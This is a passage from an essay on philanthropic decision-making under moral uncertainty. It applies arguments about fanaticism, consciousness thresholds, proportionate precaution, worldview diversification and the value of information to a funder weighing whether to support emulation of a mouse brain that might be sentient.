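He agrees that this sounds absurd but doubts that our intuitions about small chances are reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000. In another, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. These findings are good reasons to distrust people who ignore a 1 percent risk, but weaker reasons to distrust someone who thinks carefully about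 a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ and still refuses the bet.

Wilkinson then tries to show that rejecting Fanaticism is worse than accepting it. His first argument is a series of small steps. Saving ten billion people with a probability of 0.999999 seems better than saving one person for certain. Saving vastly more people, with the probability multiplied by 0.999999 again, seems better still. After about 14 million such steps the chance of saving anyone is one in a million, and it keeps falling. If each step is an improvement, the last gamble must be better than saving one person for certain. Wilkinson admits that an opponent could deny that one of the steps is an improvement.

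The second argument is harder to reject. Suppose someone thinks that a one in a billion chance of saving any number of lives is never better than saving one life for certain. Could that chance still be better than a smaller certain good, such as curing a headache?

- **If it could**, multiply the value of everything by whatever makes the headache as important as a life. The odds and proportions are the same as before, but her preference has changed.
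- **If it couldn't**, there must be two almost identical chances somewhere between one in a billion and certainty where no prize at the lower chance beats even a trivial one at the higher. For example, a 30.0000 percent chance of saving every mouse on Earth might be no better than a 30.0001 percent chance of sparing one mouse a pinch.

His last arguments are about the distant past. An opponent of Fanaticism might say that extra value matters less and less as the total grows. Then whether she should take a gamble today depends on how much happiness there has already been, including in ancient Egypt, even though her decision can't change that.

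She can avoid this by ignoring what she knows she can't affect, but her uncertainty about the past still causes problems. Almost everyone accepts the principle Wilkinson relies on here, that one option is better than another if it has at least as good a chance of reaching each level of total value and a better chance of reaching some.

Suppose a donor can either save one life for certain or take a gamble with a small chance of doing far more good, and she has no idea how much happiness there was in the Indus Valley 4,000 years ago. Saving one life lifts the world's total happiness past a given level only if the total would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life's worth. If the gamble pays off, it can make up a much larger shortfall. If her uncertainty about the past is wide enough and the prize is large enough, the gamble gives the better chance of passing every level, so she has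 to prefer it. Yet she knows that if archaeologists told her exactly how much happiness there had been, she would stop preferring the gamble, whatever they found.

These arguments show that rejecting Fanaticism has a real drawback. But they assume that value adds up without limit, so that a trillionth happy life is worth as much as the first. Some people would rather give up that assumption, even if their decisions then depend on facts about ancient Egypt. Others may prefer a slightly inconsistent rule to one that a mugger can exploit.

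Even if Wilkinson is right, his conclusion gives the funder little guidance, because enormous numbers can count in favour of emulation as easily as against it. Dyson's Wager is an argument for creating digital minds. Harris's *Summary*, a short account of Wilkinson's paper, makes this clearer by replacing the positronium with a charity that wants to simulate brains on computers. If there is a one in a quintillion chance that a grant leads to 10³⁰ miserable mouse-years, there may be a similar chance that it leads to 10³⁰ happy ones. A tiny difference between these two chances, which nobody can measure, would decide whether the grant was wonderful or terrible.

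### A threshold for moral consideration

Cut-offs can apply to beings as well as outcomes. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long, who both worked on *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, argue elsewhere that we should give a being some moral consideration if the chance that it is conscious is 1 in 1,000 or more. They chose that figure to be generous to sceptics and think the right one is much lower. The emulated mouse, at 1 in 10, is well above the cut-off.

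The best argument for this rule is that we already apply it to people. A drunk driver probably won't hurt anyone, but he is still wrong to ignore the chance that he will. The rule is also modest, since it requires the funder only to take the mouse's interests into account and doesn't specify how much weight they should get.

Sebo and Long allow that a being can pass the threshold while a particular action falls below it. If there is a 1 in 40 chance that a being matters and a 1 in 40 chance that an action would harm it if it does, the chance of harm is 1 in 1,600, and someone whose cut-off for actions was 1 in 1,000 could ignore it. This is a problem for expensive projects with many backers. The chance that the programme produces a sentient mouse is 1 in 200, which is above the cut-off, but the chance that any one grant is responsible is 1 in 2,000, which is below it. Ten foundations could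 each decide that the risk was too small to consider and together pay for the whole programme. They should apply the threshold to the programme, not to each grant.

### Precaution in proportion

Under a strict form of precaution, people assume that any serious harm whose probability is above the threshold will happen, then ask whether the benefits would justify it. If the funder assumes that her grant will produce a sentient mouse, a billion mouse-years would contain two million human-years of suffering, which is more than health aid could make up for. She would reach the same answer whether the chance of success was 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, which is hard to defend when the money has other uses.

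Birch's proportionate version avoids this because it requires precautions to match the risk. It works best for safeguards that cost very little. Suppose a clause in the grant agreement would cap the number of copies and cost $5,000 in lawyers' fees. If the cap would prevent a billion mouse-years, removing that risk is worth $70,000 to $110,000, so the clause is well worth its cost, but $10 million of safeguards would not be. The funder can reach this conclusion without knowing the exact odds, which is the main advantage of Birch's approach.

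The weakness of proportionality as a standard is that people have to know roughly how large a risk is before they can say what response is proportionate to it. A panel of citizens or experts would have trouble choosing a response if told that the harm might be worth $1 or $100 million.

### When the moral views disagree

A funder who can't decide between moral views could give each of them part of the budget. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has called this worldview diversification. She might put $40 million into health aid, $40 million into brain research and $20 million into protecting digital minds. She would then never spend the whole budget because of one argument, however large the numbers in it. Even if the possible wrong to digital minds were enormous, she would spend at most $20 million on preventing it.

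GiveWell's donors can similarly choose between standards of evidence. Its Top Charities Fund supports well-proven programmes, and its All Grants Fund also supports less certain ones that it believes will do more good on the whole. In GiveWell's 2025 year, the Top Charities Fund received $126 million and the All Grants Fund received $154 million. But both funds aim to help people, so choosing between them is easier than choosing between people and emulated mice.

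The shares in such a split are arbitrary, and the parts can work against each other. The funder might spend her $40 million on emulating a mouse and her $20 million on lawyers to stop it. The people running the two programmes would do better to bargain. The research side could agree to limit the number of copies, and the other side could fund tests for sentience that both would use.

In their 2020 book *Moral Uncertainty*, William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a more systematic method called maximising expected choiceworthiness. For each option, the funder multiplies how strongly each moral theory she finds plausible supports or opposes it by her confidence in that theory, then adds up the results. She chooses the option with the highest total. The reasoning is the same as for ordinary risks. You wouldn't drink something you thought had a 30 percent chance of being poisoned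 just because it was probably safe. If you think there is a 30 percent chance that a slightly convenient act is a terrible wrong, you have a similar reason not to do it.

The example already used this method when a 10 percent chance that a mouse's suffering counts for a tenth became a weight of 0.01. The funder can also apply it to other moral questions. Some people think causing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it. If she is 50 percent confident that harm she causes counts ten times as much, and otherwise counts it equally, she should multiply the suffering by 5.5. For a billion mouse-years, that raises the suffering from 1,000 to 5,500 human-years, still far less than the million years of life she could get from health aid.

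The method is vulnerable to its own version of the mugger's argument. If the funder is 1 percent confident in a theory on which creating a suffering being is infinitely bad, that theory will outweigh all the others. Many theories also don't assign numerical values. A Kantian who says that the mouse has no rights and a utilitarian who counts its pain are judging different things. For theories that can't be compared directly, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord suggest rescaling their scores to have the same spread, so that each has equal influence before the funder adjusts for her confidence. This stops one theory from dominating because its numbers are bigger, but it can also give a theory on which almost nothing is at stake as much influence as one that predicts a moral catastrophe.

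### Buying information first

The rules disagree less about what the funder should learn before deciding. An experiment that could change her decision, like the zebrafish project described earlier, is never worth more than the mistake it might prevent. If her best estimate is a billion mouse-years, removing the risk altogether is worth about $100,000 to her, so a perfect test for sentience is worth no more than that. If there could be a trillion, the test might be worth tens of millions. She should therefore first find out how people would use an emulated mouse and what it would cost to run, which is also much easier to study than whether the mouse feels anything.

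Information about the benefits could be worth far more. At $100 for a year of life, $100 million of health aid gains a million years. Spending it all on research with a one in ten chance of gaining 5 million years would gain 500,000 on average, so the aid is better. Now suppose a $10 million pilot study would show whether the research would produce the epilepsy treatment, and the other $90 million would be enough to finish the job. If the treatment would work, the funder continues and gains the 5 million years. Otherwise, she gives the $90 million to health aid and gains 900,000. The average is 1.31 million years, which is better than giving everything to aid.

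The pilot doesn't have to be perfect. If it missed half of the successes but never falsely indicated success, the average would still be about 1.1 million. Funding the work in stages can therefore be a good decision even when making the whole grant at once would be a mistake.

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* asks for two kinds of knowledge about possible digital minds: better ways to test for consciousness and other morally relevant features, and better ways for a society to act when its members disagree about them. The second is easy to overlook because people usually think of information as coming from a laboratory. But a funder would get more use out of laboratory results if she and her critics had agreed in advance on what to do with an ambiguous one.

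### Keeping the choice open

Some decisions prevent people from acting on what they learn later. Suppose publishing a mouse emulation would do 100 units of good if the mouse feels nothing and 500 units of harm if it is sentient, and the chance that it is sentient is 10 percent. Publishing now has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500, or 40, so it looks worthwhile. If the funder could wait for a reliable test and publish only if the mouse turned out to feel nothing, the expected value would be 90. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 50 units, minus any loss from the delay.

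This argument depends on someone developing a reliable test for sentience, which may never happen. By waiting, the funder could still learn how many people want copies, whether governments have passed laws to protect those copies, and whether partial models are good enough for medicine. She can learn all of that without publishing anything.

Bradley and Saad, who favour delay, warn that the option of never creating systems like Emma may not last. Once one company can build and sell a mouse emulation, a foundation that decides against emulation will have much less influence over what happens.

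Delay can also kill people, and the effects of aid are uncertain too. *How one organization is trying to close the funding gap* (Childs, 2026) describes how GiveWell considered a grant to a medical charity in northern Cameroon after the United States cut its foreign aid. The charity had already reduced its work in one area from 14 health centres to 4. Its figures for how many children it saved looked implausibly high, and GiveWell couldn't send independent researchers to check them because the region was a conflict zone. A GiveWell researcher found the director of a local hospital, who said it would be a catastrophe if the charity left. GiveWell approved $1.9 million for one year.

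Phoning a hospital director was an easy way to get information, and the answer came soon enough to be useful. Because the grant was limited to one year, GiveWell could also review it before paying for a second. Some of its other grants depend on recipients meeting agreed benchmarks, so it may pay less than it promised.

An emulation funder could fund the 2025 report's detail-first strategy on similar terms. She might pay $5 million for the work on worms and flies, then $10 million for fish, and consider mammals only if the earlier models had passed tests she chose in advance. Running an emulation of a whole mouse brain would come last, because it is the first step that could create a victim.

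Small grants can also lead to a project that nobody would have agreed to fund at the start. Each stage makes the next one cheaper and gives more people jobs that depend on the work continuing. Each stage may carry a risk too small to pass anybody's threshold. The funder should therefore estimate the risk of all the stages together before she pays for the first.
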